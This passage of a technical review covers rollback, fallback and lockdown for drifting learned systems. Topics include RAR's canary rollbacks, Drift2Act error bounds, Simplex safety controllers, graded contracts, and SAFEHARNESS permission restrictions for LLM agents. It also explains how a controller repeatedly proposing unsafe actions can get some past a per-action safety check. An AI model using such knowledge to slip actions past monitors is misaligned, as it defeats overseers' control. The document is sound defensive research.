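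The corruption check uses only the inputs, so RAR can react without waiting for labels. RAR also rolls back if labels stop arriving and a canary stage times out, instead of accepting a model it could not check.

RAR can roll back only during the canary. Once a new model passes, it becomes the reference, and if it fails later, RAR can only alert or retrain. The experiments therefore tested quickly reversing a new model, not returning to a baseline the operator approved months ago.

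### Disagreement with the old model

Frequent disagreement between a new model and the old one is a poor reason to roll back while labels are late. If there are only two possible answers, exactly one model is right whenever they disagree, but the disagreement does not show which. On a stream whose correct answers flip, as in the earlier example, rolling back because of disagreement would discard the models that had learned the most.

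Sadeghian and colleagues' method, RAR, checks for a more specific sign of failure. When labels are unavailable, it abandons a new model only if that model gives the same answer to every input in a window, the old model's answers to those inputs vary, and the two models often disagree. A retrained model that has learned a real change should still vary its answers, so RAR would keep it.

A large KL divergence from the baseline has the same weakness when used as a rollback trigger, so the operator should treat it only as a reason to examine the new policy.

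### Holds after a rollback

After a rollback, a system can fall into a loop. It retrains on faulty data, the canary rejects the result, the detector raises another alarm, and the system retrains on the same data. RAR breaks the loop by blocking retraining for a period that depends on the cause of the rollback.

If the cause was corrupted input, the hold ends after 200 consecutive clean inputs, or after 5,000 observations at the latest, with no emergency override. If the cause was a poor new model, the hold lasts 1,500 observations. RAR can end this hold early if a minimum time has passed, accuracy has fallen far below the usual retraining threshold, enough labels are available, and the inputs are clean.

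It is hard to set a single cooldown for both corrupted input and real change. A short cooldown can expire while the input is still corrupted, so the loop resumes, but a longer one can keep the system from learning about a real change that arrives soon after engineers repair the data feed.

Sadeghian and colleagues built a stream with corruption followed by real drift to demonstrate this second failure, but the demonstration did not work. On every run, an unrelated quality rollback started the single cooldown about 4,000 observations before the corruption began. The cooldown was still running when the corruption arrived, but it expired before the real drift. Both versions could therefore retrain when the drift came, and their results were practically the same.

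They then built another stream in which the corruption caused the first rollback. It had 2,266 corrupted observations, 500 clean ones and then the drift. In all 30 runs, the single cooldown was still in force when the drift began, while the hold in RAR had ended 146 observations before the drift. RAR's accuracy was 67.0%, compared with 62.5% for the single cooldown. This proves that the failure can happen, but not how often it would. If the drift had begun 200 observations earlier, both versions would still have been locked when it started.

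### What the experiments found

Sadeghian and colleagues compared RAR with six alternatives on 13 streams. Eight streams were real records, including electricity prices, forest cover, weather, flight delays and insect sensors. The other five added artificial drift or corruption to such records. The alternatives were:

- never responding;
- retraining every 2,700 observations;
- retraining at every detector alarm and deploying the result at once;
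- retraining at every alarm, but with the two-stage canary;
- raising alerts without ever changing the model;
- retraining at an alarm only when the expected gain exceeds the cost.

Each policy scored one point per correct prediction, minus penalties for its actions. The penalty for retraining varied, and the researchers expressed it as a number of wrong predictions, with one as the reference value. An alert carried 5% of the retraining penalty and a rollback 20%.

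The 30 random seeds used to run each policy with a canary changed only which inputs went to the new model during its first stage. Agreement across seeds therefore shows that a result does not depend on this routing. The result may still not hold on other data, especially since 12 of the 13 streams came from five data sets.

RAR was not the best policy overall. At the reference cost, one of the two policies that retrained most freely had the highest score on every stream, except for a tie on a stream without drift. On three streams, RAR beat the policy of retraining at every alarm. Its average rank among the six policies that ignore costs was 3.65, not significantly different from that of any other.

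RAR did better when retraining was expensive. On four streams, it beat never responding, retraining on a schedule and retraining at every alarm across the same clear range of retraining costs.

| Stream | Cost of one retraining, in wrong predictions |
|---|---|
| Electricity prices with corruption, then drift | 41 to 1,013 |
| Forest cover, as recorded | 146 to 1,706 |
| Forest cover with gradual drift added | 162 to 1,984 |
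| Electricity prices with abrupt drift added | 237 to 961 |

Below each range, retraining more often is worthwhile, and above it, doing nothing is better. Four other streams had no such range, and on five more the results differed between seeds. The four streams with a range come from only two data sets, only one of which is an unmodified record.

The researchers had planned to study costs between 0.1 and 5, so every range starts well above the costs they had expected to matter. Whether real costs fall inside these ranges depends on the product. On a news page, one wrong prediction may lose a click, and a training run with its validation could easily cost as much as several hundred lost clicks. In a medical product, a single error may cost more than a training run.

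RAR did less well against the policy that weighs costs, which retrains when the accuracy lost, multiplied by the expected number of observations until the next alarm, exceeds the cost of retraining. At costs of 10 or less, the cost-weighing policy beat RAR on 10 of the 13 streams. At a cost of 100, RAR was ahead on five. At a cost of 1,000, RAR won on five and clearly lost on seven. Two of RAR's wins at that cost were very large, partly because the cost-weighing policy had almost stopped retraining on the forest data and its accuracy had fallen to 43% and 25%.

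Sadeghian and colleagues predicted that rollback would prevent much of the loss from corrupted data. They planned to test this on a stream of flight records with subtle corruption added, which the input check caught only 0.5% of the time by design. Their main experiment used a stream with obvious corruption instead, so they ran the planned test later as a follow-up, with its rules fixed beforehand.

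RAR rolled back for poor quality, as designed, on 22 of 30 seeds after the corruption began. It still scored 25,819 points below the policy of retraining at every alarm, a gap of nearly 5% of all predictions, and it was behind on all 30 seeds.

RAR probably trails because it trains on less data. It can retrain once 70% of the window has labels, so on the stream with obvious corruption its new models learned from 1,890 to 2,289 examples, while the other policies used 2,700. The relation between flights and delays had not changed, so RAR gained nothing by restricting itself to recent examples. The type of model also mattered. On the same stream, replacing the decision tree with a simple statistical classifier raised accuracy from 54.3% to 58.3%. This added 21,573 correct predictions, nearly as many as the 22,796 points by which RAR trailed retraining at every alarm.

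Removing the canary from RAR raised its score on 11 of the 13 streams at the reference cost, lowered it on one and left it unchanged on one. The change also eliminated every rollback, because RAR can roll back only during the canary. Adding the canary to a policy that retrains at every alarm lowered the score on 11 streams and raised it on one.

The canary rejected many models that would have helped. On the forest data, the simpler policy with a canary rolled back about 57 times per run. Each new model was judged on only a few hundred labelled observations, which did not always resemble the thousands that followed. A more precise comparison would not fix this. When the researchers sampled more evenly in the first stage, the accuracy estimates became more than twice as precise, but scores on the electricity data did not improve.

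This is good evidence against using a canary where retraining takes few resources and all errors are equally harmful, but weaker evidence against using one for the support assistant. The scoring treats all wrong predictions alike, so a new model that makes fewer mistakes overall but starts promising refunds would count as an improvement. The test also didn't measure how much harm a canary prevents when a new model is bad. Sadeghian and colleagues had planned to compare the old and new models on the same 5,000 observations after each retraining, but some retrainings came too close to the end of a stream, and they stopped the test rather than invent a rule for those cases afterwards.

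RAR did reduce unnecessary retraining. On the stream with abrupt drift, it retrained a total of 60 times before the drift across 30 seeds, compared with 510 times for retraining at every alarm. Some of those retrainings may have been useful, because the underlying records themselves contain drift. On a stream of poker hands with almost no drift, RAR never retrained or rolled back, while the scheduled policy retrained 379 times needlessly. The scores may understate how much this helps an operator who has to validate every new model by hand.

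### Late labels

RAR waits for labels three times, before retraining and in each stage of the canary. With labels 800 observations late, the shortest time from the start of a drift to an accepted new model is

(800 + 1,890) + (800 + 1,500) + (800 + 600) = 6,390 observations.

The 1,890 is 70% of the training window. The 1,500 is the number of inputs that must arrive for the new model to receive 300, since it gets one in five. If labels arrived immediately, the total would be 3,990, so late labels account for more than a third of the actual total.

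If conditions change again within that time, RAR accepts models suited to conditions that no longer hold. On a stream whose drift reversed every 2,253 observations, it did worse than never responding on 25 of 30 seeds. Its best result on an unmodified stream came from insect-sensor records with changes at least 25,497 observations apart, where it beat retraining at every alarm by 2,769 points, or 0.8% of predictions. Sadeghian and colleagues had predicted this pattern, but only seven streams could test it, and one favourable result reversed when they changed the type of model.

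Removing the label delay raised RAR's score by an average of 1,796 points on one group of four streams but lowered it by 21,179 on two insect-sensor streams. Other settings also had unpredictable effects. Sending 10% of traffic to the new model instead of 20% gained 12,384 points on one stream and lost 2,945 on another. An operator should therefore test any of these settings on the system's own past data before adopting them.

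Inverse propensity scoring has a similar problem with delay, because it can use only decisions whose rewards have arrived. If customers take a week to report a broken refund promise, the estimate describes the assistant as it was a week ago.

### Tying the response to a limit on error

While RAR waits, it lets the current model keep serving. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter scheme, Drift2Act, which lets a model keep predicting only while there is statistical evidence that its error rate is acceptable.

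At each step, Drift2Act picks recent inputs at random, obtains their labels and computes an upper bound on the error rate:

*U* = observed error + √[ln(π²*n*²/(6*δ*ₜ)) / (2*n*)],

where *n* is the number of labels, π is the ordinary constant and *δ*ₜ is the permitted chance of a mistake at step *t*. These chances shrink as *t* grows and add up to 5%, so there is at least a 95% chance that the bound holds at every step. This makes it anytime-valid in the sense introduced for alarms.

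If *U* is at most 0.20, the system takes a minor action, such as adjusting its stated confidence or making a small update, depending on which kind of drift it estimates is most likely. If *U* is above 0.20, it stops predicting on selected inputs and sends them to a fallback such as human review. It then schedules a rollback, or retraining if it has rolled back too recently.

Keeping the bound under the limit takes many labels. The published formula gives a bound of 0.26 at the first step for 100 labels with no errors, which is already over the limit. At step 1,000, the system needs about 370 labels with no errors, or about 1,600 if the observed error rate is 10%. These numbers fall if the labels cover most of the recent inputs. When labels arrive late, fewer are available to count, so the bound rises and the system becomes more cautious. But the bound then describes inputs from before the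 delay, so it may miss a sudden change since then.

The labels must also come from a random sample. If the support assistant's operator reviewed only conversations that customers had complained about, the guarantee would not hold.

Lamaakal and colleagues tested the scheme on two image collections and one artificial stream. The table gives the results for tissue images from a series of hospitals. A violation is a step where the error rate on served predictions exceeded 20%.

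| Policy | Violations | Steps to recover | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 46 | 210 | 3.2 |
| Adapt continuously | 3 | 74 | 58.0 |
| Retrain on a schedule | 9 | 96 | 41.5 |
| Abstain when uncertain | 14 | 160 | 9.8 |
| Drift2Act without the bound | 7 | 98 | 18.7 |
| Drift2Act | 0 | 62 | 24.6 |

The bound also reduced violations from 11 to 1 on the other image collection and from 8 to 0 on the artificial stream. But a system can avoid violations by handing difficult cases to people, and the main results include neither the share of cases the system handed over nor error bars.

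The total costs are hard to reconcile with the listed cost of each action. Continuous adaptation is listed at 1 per step and took 74 steps to recover, yet its total is only 58. The alarm-only policy takes no action with a listed cost, yet its total is 3.2. The totals may use a different scale from the listed costs, so they are not a sound basis for planning a budget.

Drift2Act's order of responses also seems questionable, because once the bound exceeds the limit, it tries a rollback before retraining, whatever kind of drift it has inferred. Rolling back first suits a faulty update, or a stream that returns to an earlier hospital, as the test stream did. After concept drift, however, a rollback would restore a version that fits the current data even less well. The waiting period after a rollback is also the same whatever the cause, so the lock that Sadeghian and colleagues produced with a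 single cooldown could occur here too.

No one has compared the two schemes on the same data, and they have different goals. RAR is designed to get the most correct predictions for the cost, even if service is poor for a period while it collects evidence. Drift2Act is meant to keep errors below a limit, with people handling some of the work. That suits systems whose errors are dangerous, provided that someone is available to take over. How a fixed policy should take control during a task is a separate problem.

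### Choosing a response

The operator's choice depends mostly on where the change came from and on whether outcomes are available yet.

| What the operator finds | Response |
|---|---|
| Results on stored requests have changed for the worse, and the baseline is estimated to do better on recent traffic | Roll back |
| Results on stored requests are the same, but the correct responses to live requests have changed, and enough recent labels are available | Retrain |
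| The detector has raised an alarm, but labels are missing or the loss is within the noise | Wait, with closer monitoring |
| The input data are corrupted | Stop learning and repair the feed; roll back only if a version has already learned from the faulty data |
| Only the mix of requests has changed | Keep the current version, and test it on the new mix |

The operator can calculate how many requests will fail because of waiting. Suppose the support assistant handles 1,000 requests a day and its success rate has fallen by 5 points. If it takes a week to collect enough labels, waiting leads to about 350 additional failures. If the next change is a month away, retraining could prevent up to 1,500. Retraining would then be worthwhile even if the operator considered its expense equivalent to several hundred failures, as long as the new model restores most of the lost success rate. If conditions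 change every few days, the same retraining would not prevent enough failures to justify its expense, and the operator needs a less expensive way to update.

Sometimes the policy and the world change at the same time. Cursor's coding agent might have learned to avoid risky edits in the same month that programmers began to use a new language. A rollback would remove both the bad habit and what the agent had learned about the language. The operator could restore the older version for now, correct the reward and retrain that version on the recent data, leaving out any data that the fault had distorted.

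The more harm the system may be doing, the less evidence the operator should collect before rolling back. If the assistant may be promising refunds that the company does not owe, the operator should restore the baseline at once and estimate afterwards whether that was right, because a needless rollback does little harm by comparison. If its answers may only have become slightly less helpful, the operator can try the baseline on a small share of customers before restoring it for everyone.

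## When should a fixed safe policy take control?

A fixed safe policy should take control while it can still prevent harm. In a moving vehicle, there may be less than a second to act, which is far too little time to collect the evidence that guides a rollback. The operator therefore has to choose the fallback policy and its trigger in advance.

### Three forms of lockdown

Handing control to a fixed safe policy is the most drastic form of lockdown, and the mildest is freezing learning while keeping the current policy in service. Freezing suits a system whose input data are corrupted, but it doesn't stop harm the policy already causes. For example, an assistant that has learned to promise refunds will keep promising them.

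An operator can also leave the learned policy in charge but restrict what it may do, for example by removing the support assistant's access to the refund system. *Safety Considerations in Deep Control Policies with Safety Barrier Certificates Under Uncertainty* (Hirshberg, Vemprala and Kapoor, 2020) describes a wrapper for continuous actions such as steering. The wrapper checks each action a neural network proposes and, if the action would break a safety condition, changes it as little as possible to satisfy the condition.

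A fallback policy should take full control when no small correction would be enough, or when the operator no longer trusts any of the learned policy's outputs.

### The Simplex architecture

The standard design for a handover is the Simplex architecture. Engineers devised it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems, as Nesti, Salamini and colleagues explain in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It is useful for learned controllers because, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), complete verification of realistic systems with learned parts is still out of reach. Simplex has three components:

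- The learned controller performs well, but nobody has proved it safe.
- The verified controller is simpler, and engineers have proved that it keeps the system safe from a known set of states.
- The decision module chooses which controller acts.

The known set of states is called the recoverable set. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a set that contains no unsafe states and that is closed under the verified controller, meaning that if this controller acts in any state in the set, the next state is also in the set. A system that starts in the set therefore stays safe as long as the verified controller remains in charge.

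At every time step, the architecture works as follows:

1. The learned controller proposes an action.
2. The decision module predicts the state that the action would lead to, or all the states it could lead to if the outcome is uncertain.
3. If every predicted state is recoverable, the system carries out the action.
4. Otherwise the verified controller takes over. The system is still in the recoverable set, because the module checked the previous action in the same way.

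Suppose a learned controller drives a vehicle at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and the verified controller brakes at 5 m/s². The vehicle needs *v*²/(2*a*) = 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m to stop. The decision module acts every 0.5 s, during which the vehicle travels 10 m at constant speed. The module can therefore leave the learned controller in charge for another half-second only if at least 50 m remain.

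If 52 m remain at one decision, the learned controller may continue, and braking begins at the next decision with 42 m left. If the limit were 45 m, the learned controller could continue with 46 m left, and braking would begin at 36 m, which is too late.

The 50 m limit also depends on the proposed action. If the learned controller proposes accelerating at 2 m/s², the vehicle will cover 10.25 m in the next half-second and reach 21 m/s. It will then need 44.1 m to stop, so the limit for that action is about 54 m. For this reason, the decision module in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) monitors the proposed actions as well as the state.

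### State triggers and distance triggers

The braking calculation does not use a baseline. At 49 m the module would override even the operator-approved policy, and at 200 m it would let a heavily changed policy drive on. A trigger based on the state can therefore catch a fault that the baseline shares. If both versions fail to react to a fallen tree, the KL divergence between them is zero, but the decision module still brakes as long as its own sensors detect the tree.

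A state trigger misses any harm that its designers did not define as unsafe. For example, a vehicle that avoids every obstacle can still run out of fuel before it arrives. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that existing filters focus on collisions, road boundaries and local manoeuvres. It proposes also checking whether the vehicle could still reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget after carrying out a command.

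A state trigger would also miss the support assistant's gradual shift from referrals to answers, since no single answer is unsafe. Comparing its responses with the baseline's on stored requests would reveal the shift. An operator worried about both sudden danger and gradual change needs both triggers. The state trigger should be able to act at once, and the distance trigger should prompt an investigation.

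The support assistant has something like a recoverable set for refunds. Referring the customer to a human can prevent the loss only before the assistant sends a promise of a refund, so the check has to examine each draft reply before the customer sees it.

### Retraining during the fallback

In the original Simplex design, the learned controller stays off until a person re-enables it. Phan and colleagues developed a neural version that retrains the learned controller while the verified one runs, and later switches back automatically.

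During the fallback, the neural network keeps proposing actions in a shadow run. A simulator predicts the result of each proposed action one step ahead, and the trainer heavily penalizes any action that would take the system out of the recoverable set. The trainer could instead teach the network to copy the verified controller, but the network might then lose the performance that made it worth using.

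Training on the unsafe proposals, with penalties, was essential. In a simulated pendulum task, Phan and colleagues compared this method with one that replaced each unsafe action with a safe one and trained on the replacement. After a million training steps, the networks trained on replacements took an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, while those trained with penalties never took one.

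The researchers then had a simulated rover cross a field of 12 obstacles 10,000 times. The verified controller took over in 456 runs, and the network received about 71,000 updates during those takeovers. The table shows how the network performed without the verified controller from the same 1,000 starting points.

| Updates during fallback | Took an unrecoverable action | Ran out of time | Reached the target |
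|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

Extending the original training by three million steps helped less than retraining during the fallback, probably because that retraining concentrates on situations the network handles badly. The retrained network failed in 8 of 1,000 runs, so it still needed the decision module. The obstacles also stayed in the same places during training and testing.

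Another experiment simulated an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Its verified controller can only turn the pump off. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network, and 250 of the first 400 runs led to a handover, but none of the next 9,600 did. The paper reports only 61 updates, although each of those 250 runs should have produced at least one.

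These results depend on an accurate model of the system and full knowledge of its state. Retraining during the fallback also creates policy drift, because the network that regains control is no longer the version someone approved. The rover's decision module checks only for collisions, so before the retrained network regains control, the operator should compare it with the baseline.

### Falling back when the policy is uncertain

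Some systems have no clear recoverable set. In video streaming, one poor choice of resolution does little harm, but repeated poor choices make the video blurry or interrupt it. For such systems, *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) proposes handing control to the safe policy when the learned policy appears to be outside the conditions it trained on.

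Their learned policy, Pensieve, chooses among six resolutions for each four-second piece of video. The fallback is a simple rule based on how much video the player has stored ahead. The score rewards high resolution and penalises pauses and frequent changes. Rotman and colleagues tested three warning signals:

- Novelty of the inputs. A detector learns what network speeds looked like during training, and the fallback takes over after three unfamiliar readings in a row.
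- Disagreement about actions. Five copies of Pensieve, trained from different random starting points, each give probabilities for the next action. The monitor drops the two furthest from the average and adds up the KL divergences of the other three from their average.
- Disagreement about value. Five networks predict the future score under a single policy, and the monitor measures how much they differ in the same way.

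For both kinds of disagreement, the fallback takes over when the signal's variation over the last five steps exceeds a threshold several times in a row. The researchers set the thresholds so that all three schemes performed equally well under familiar conditions.

The experiments used six sets of network records, two from mobile networks in Norway and Belgium and four artificial. When the training and test records came from the same set, Pensieve always beat the simple rule, and the versions with a fallback scored between the two. In the 30 combinations with different training and test sets, Pensieve usually did worse than the simple rule and sometimes worse than choosing at random.

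All three signals improved Pensieve's average, median and worst-case scores in the unfamiliar combinations, but disagreement about actions did much worse than the other two, and its average was still below that of random choice. Novelty detection had the best average and worst-case scores, while disagreement about value had the highest single score.

Rotman and colleagues suggest that the five copies disagreed even in familiar conditions because they had learned different but equally good policies. A threshold high enough to tolerate this disagreement was too high to detect unfamiliar conditions. Novelty detection also took the least time to train, at under eight seconds, compared with about eight hours for each copy of Pensieve.

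The study used emulated networks and one video, and does not specify when Pensieve should regain control. It is still useful evidence that a fallback policy can help without a proof of safety, as long as it works in a wide range of conditions.

### Guarantees for a controller that keeps changing

Simplex is attractive for learning systems because its safety proof should still hold when the learned controller changes. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) show in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* that the proof does not carry over in this way for a common type of decision module, which tests each proposed action separately.

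As with repeated drift tests, the chance of at least one error grows with the number of tries. If the test wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe actions and its errors are independent, a planner that keeps proposing unsafe actions has a 40% chance of having at least one accepted in ten tries and a 92% chance in fifty. This is true even if the planner isn't trying to deceive the test. A learned controller that drifts towards making more proposals would therefore weaken the protection, even if each proposal were no worse than before.

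The solution is to compute the whole set of permitted actions before looking at any proposal, and to limit the chance that this set contains even one unsafe action. The learned controller can then choose from the set in any way without increasing the risk. Wan and colleagues prove that the probability of a safety violation over a whole run is at most

Σ *α*(*t*) + *η*,

where *α*(*t*) is the largest chance that the set at step *t* contains an unsafe action, and *η* is the remaining risk in the design of the fallback. With *α*(*t*) at one in a million for each of 1,000 steps and *η* at 0.001, the limit is 0.002. It holds even if someone replaces the learned controller during the run, as long as the controller cannot bypass the decision module or influence its calculation.

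A controller that drifts badly can remain safe while the decision module overrides it almost constantly. Operators should record how often handovers occur, because a rising rate may be an early sign of policy drift or a changed environment.

Wan and colleagues also prove that a decision module cannot be both safe and useful if its sensors can't distinguish situations that need different responses. Suppose that sensor readings on dry road and on thin ice have a total variation distance of 0.10. If the module must not wrongly allow the learned controller's action on ice more than 5% of the time, it can allow the same action on dry road at most 15% of the time. A better sensor would raise that 15% limit, but more training of the learned controller would not.

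The fallback must also keep working when the learned component fails. Nesti and colleagues run the neural network and the safety functions under separate operating systems on one chip, so a late output or a cyberattack on the network's side does not disable the fallback. They tested the design on a physical pendulum and a wheeled rover, and report that the fallback prevented faults caused by the learned component. They calculated part of the recoverable set for the pendulum, but the rover was too complex for this, so they used limits on its speed and distance from obstacles.

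Other researchers have applied Simplex to robots that learn while operating. *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024) reports that a four-legged robot using Simplex remained safe in the episodes examined while it continued learning on real hardware, but that safety was not assured without Simplex. In *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments* (2025), the safe controller also teaches the learned one. The paper warns that if the settings are poorly chosen, the safe controller dominates and the learned one never develops a high-performance policy.

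### Graded responses

Many systems can reduce risk without a full handover. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (Wu and Xu, 2026) proposes a contract that matches the response to the severity of a violation. The paper studies a language model whose weights stay the same while the software that runs it changes. Different number formats and calculation methods can slightly alter the model's output probabilities, and therefore its policy.

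Each clause of the contract limits one measure for particular groups of requests and assigns a severity to exceeding that limit. Wu and Xu used 500 questions to test seven software configurations against a high-precision reference.

| Worst violation | Response | Configurations |
|---|---|---|
| None | Promote the configuration | 1 |
| Minor | Log the violation | 1 |
| Moderate | Guard the affected requests, for example by sending them to a more precise configuration | 3 |
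| Severe | Fall back to the reference | 2 |

Checking groups of requests separately caught failures that an overall average would have missed. One clause allowed at most 15% of questions in any group to exceed a drift limit. The three guarded configurations exceeded that limit on only 9% to 11% of all questions, but on 27% to 34% of those where the model was nearly undecided between two tokens.

During live service, Wu and Xu use a health score equal to 1 minus the largest ratio of a measured value to its limit. If the worst measure has reached 80% of its limit, the score is 0.2. A configuration serves normally while its score is above an upper threshold, uses the guarded route when the score is between the upper and lower thresholds, and is replaced by the reference when the score falls below the lower one. Good results on some measures cannot offset a failure on another, as they could in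 a weighted sum.

However, the health score does not account for the severity the contract assigns to each violation. One configuration had a response time of 433 ms against a limit of 50 ms. The contract treats this as minor and only logs it, but the configuration's health score would be −7.7, low enough to trigger a fallback under almost any threshold. The experiment also covered only one model and the first token of each answer, so the limits would need testing on longer answers and on model versions that differ because of learning.

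In *SAFEHARNESS*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead sort an agent's tool permissions into five levels of risk: reading, writing, running programs, using the network, and destructive actions such as deleting a database. After a confirmed attack, the system restores the last saved state and removes the agent's highest remaining permission. If the sign of danger is less certain, it only removes the permission. After a run of safe steps, such as five, the agent regains one level.

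An agent that commits three violations can therefore only read and write, and needs 15 safe steps to regain full access. But safe behaviour under restrictions is weak evidence of how the agent will behave once they are lifted. For example, an agent without network access can't misuse the network, so five harmless file reads are little help in deciding whether to restore that access. The rule would be stronger if the agent also had to pass a test of whether it uses a permission safely before regaining it.

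The full system has other defences, including filters on incoming text and checks on each tool call. In its simplest set-up, with one of the two models tested, it reduced unsafe behaviour from 51.2% to 28.7% of tasks, while the completion rate fell only from 95.3% to 94.3%. With two agents working together, unsafe behaviour fell from 45.0% to 26.3%, but completion fell from 86.5% to 77.9%.

It is unclear how much the graded permissions contributed to these results. Agents in the simplest setup took at most five steps per task, so a five-step recovery rule would rarely have had time to take effect. The tools were simulated. The same language model that screened tool calls inside the system also judged the results, so it could have missed the same unsafe actions twice.

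### Conditions for leaving lockdown

A system that returns control to the network as soon as the trigger clears may switch back and forth. Phan and colleagues prevent this with a stricter condition for return than for handover. At full speed, the rover's verified controller takes over if the next step would leave less than 0.41 m to the nearest obstacle. The network regains control only when at least 0.81 m remain, which rules out another handover for the next four steps. For the artificial pancreas, the system simulates the network's actions ten steps ahead and returns control if none would trigger a handover.

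These conditions show that the immediate danger has passed, which is enough if an unusual situation caused the handover. If policy drift caused it, the learned policy may repeat the fault when the situation returns. The operator should then require a repaired version to pass tests on the stored situations and on the case that triggered the lockdown. Where possible, the repaired version should also start with a canary release.

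### What a fallback costs

A needless handover gives up the learned policy's advantage. If the learned policy succeeds in 90% of cases and the fallback in 70%, needless handovers in 10% of cases lower overall success by 2 percentage points. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) proposes reducing such losses by letting the safe and learned components share information about what they perceive, as well as switching between them.

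Switching can also cause harm. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) cites pacemakers as a case where sudden changes of control are a problem, and proposes a weighted mixture of the two controllers' outputs. But if one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, the average goes straight into the tree, so a mixture needs its own safety proof.

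The fallback may also stop being safe as conditions change. On a wet road where the vehicle can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 67 m to stop from 20 m/s. If it starts braking 50 m from the obstacle, it hits it at 10 m/s. The operator has to recalculate the recoverable set whenever the vehicle's brakes, load or surroundings change, even if the learned controller stays the same.

In the artificial pancreas experiment, turning off the pump cannot remove insulin that the patient has already received, so the fallback has to take control before the pump delivers an excessive dose. The recoverable set also guards only against low blood sugar, so a patient left on the fallback for too long could develop high blood sugar.

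An older version of the same network may be suitable for a rollback but a poor emergency fallback, because it can share the newer version's faults. *GURU* (2026), a proposal for automating engineering work, cites experience from nuclear plants, where the main concern about several systems failing together is software faults shared by identical copies. The established defence is to build the backup differently. *GURU* therefore pairs its learned agents with conventional solvers and uses a rules engine to decide between them.

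A full fallback for the support assistant would refer every customer to a human. If the assistant handles 1,000 requests a day and normally refers 250, this would quadruple the staff's work, and customers might wait days for an answer. If a quarter of the requests are disputes and the rest are routine questions, referring every dispute and letting the assistant handle routine questions as usual would produce about 380 referrals a day. This partial fallback is better when the fault affects only refund disputes. The operator can keep the full fallback for faults that could affect any reply.

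## How well have rollbacks worked in tests and in deployed products?

Reloading a stored version usually brings back the earlier behaviour, but it does not undo what the drifted version has already done.

### What a rollback restores and what it leaves behind

A complete rollback restores the configuration as well as the model's weights. In most of the product failures described below, the weights had not changed, so reloading them alone would not have fixed the problem.

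Suppose the support assistant offered refunds too freely for two weeks before its operator restored the baseline. Several effects would remain:

- If the assistant keeps notes on customers, the baseline will find entries such as "refund agreed" and may confirm refunds it would never have offered.
- The conversations from those two weeks are still in the logs. If the operator trains the next version on them, it may learn the same habit.
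- The company has paid some refunds and promised others.
- Customers who heard about the refunds will expect the same treatment.

The operator could restore the assistant's memory from before the fault, but this would also delete two weeks of correct notes, such as new addresses. A better approach is to record which version wrote each note and log entry, so that staff can review the suspect notes and leave the suspect conversations out of training.

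### The recoverability factor

Konduru (2026), in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, proposes a measure of how much of a behavioural change a rollback removes. The recoverability factor is

RF = 1 − KL(*b* ‖ *r*) / KL(*b* ‖ *n*),

where *b* is the baseline, *n* is the changed policy and *r* is the policy after the rollback. Each KL divergence is an average over a fixed set of prompts. The factor is 1 if the old behaviour returns completely and 0 if the divergence is as large as before.

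The support assistant's original shift had a divergence of 0.056 nats. Suppose the operator has lost the baseline's weights and tries to undo the shift by retraining on old conversations. Retraining brings the probabilities of answering, referring and refusing to 0.73, 0.24 and 0.03. The remaining divergence is 0.006 nats, so the recoverability factor is 0.89. Despite this high factor, the assistant still refuses 40% less often than the baseline did.

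The factor also depends on how large the original change was. If the fault had swapped the probabilities of answering and refusing, which would be a divergence of 1.72 nats, the same repaired policy would score 0.996. An operator should therefore also check the remaining divergence. Konduru gives the factor's range as 0 to 1, but it becomes negative if a repair leaves the policy further from the baseline than the fault did.

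Restoring an exact snapshot always scores 1 if the software and numerical precision are also the same. Identical weights then give identical probabilities on the same prompts, so no divergence remains, however large it was before. A score of 1 confirms that the copy is intact, but it is not evidence that rolling back was the right decision. The score is more informative when the operator measures it on the live service. If the operator restored the weights but missed an edited system prompt, the service will still differ from the baseline and score below 1.

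Konduru used the factor to compare two ways of adapting Qwen language models. The first trains an adapter, a small set of additional weights, without changing the original weights. Removing the whole adapter brought the divergence below 0.000001 nats, for a score of 1. This result also follows from the design, because removing the adapter leaves only the original weights.

Removing only part of the adapter had much less predictable effects. As Konduru removed more of it, the divergence rose from about 0.01 to 18.6 nats before falling to zero. These intermediate figures may be wrong, since the same table includes a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 9.63, above that measure's maximum of 0.69.

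The second way changes the original weights directly and keeps no copy. Konduru reports a score of 0 for it, because the divergence was as large after the attempted reset as before. Another table in the paper contradicts this, giving scores of 30%, 40% and 10% for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Konduru concludes that recovery becomes harder as models grow, but the 3-billion-parameter model scored higher than the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

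The study therefore supports keeping a copy, but it is poor evidence of how well an operator could undo a change without one. Copies of adapters take little storage, since each version is only a small set of weights. The operator still has to keep the approved adapter, because if the support assistant's baseline was a general model with an adapter, removing the adapter would leave only the general model, which nobody had approved for customer support.

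### An experiment with simulated robots

*Governed Capability Evolution* tests rollback as part of a longer process for upgrading a robot's skills. The robot is a simulated arm that grasps, aligns and places objects, with a separate software module for each skill. The researchers prepared 14 new versions of each module, six sound and eight with planted faults. A faulty version might be incompatible with the rest of the system, request wider permissions, move too aggressively or lack the functions needed for a rollback.

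They compared three systems over six rounds of upgrades. The static system kept its original modules, and the naive system installed every new version at once. The governed system put each version through several stages:

1. It checked the version's interface, permissions and behaviour, and whether a rollback would still be possible.
2. It ran the version in a sandbox, an isolated test environment.
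3. It ran the version in a shadow run beside the active one.
4. It activated versions that passed, then monitored them and rolled back if they drifted.

The table gives the averages for the last round over 15 runs with different random seeds.

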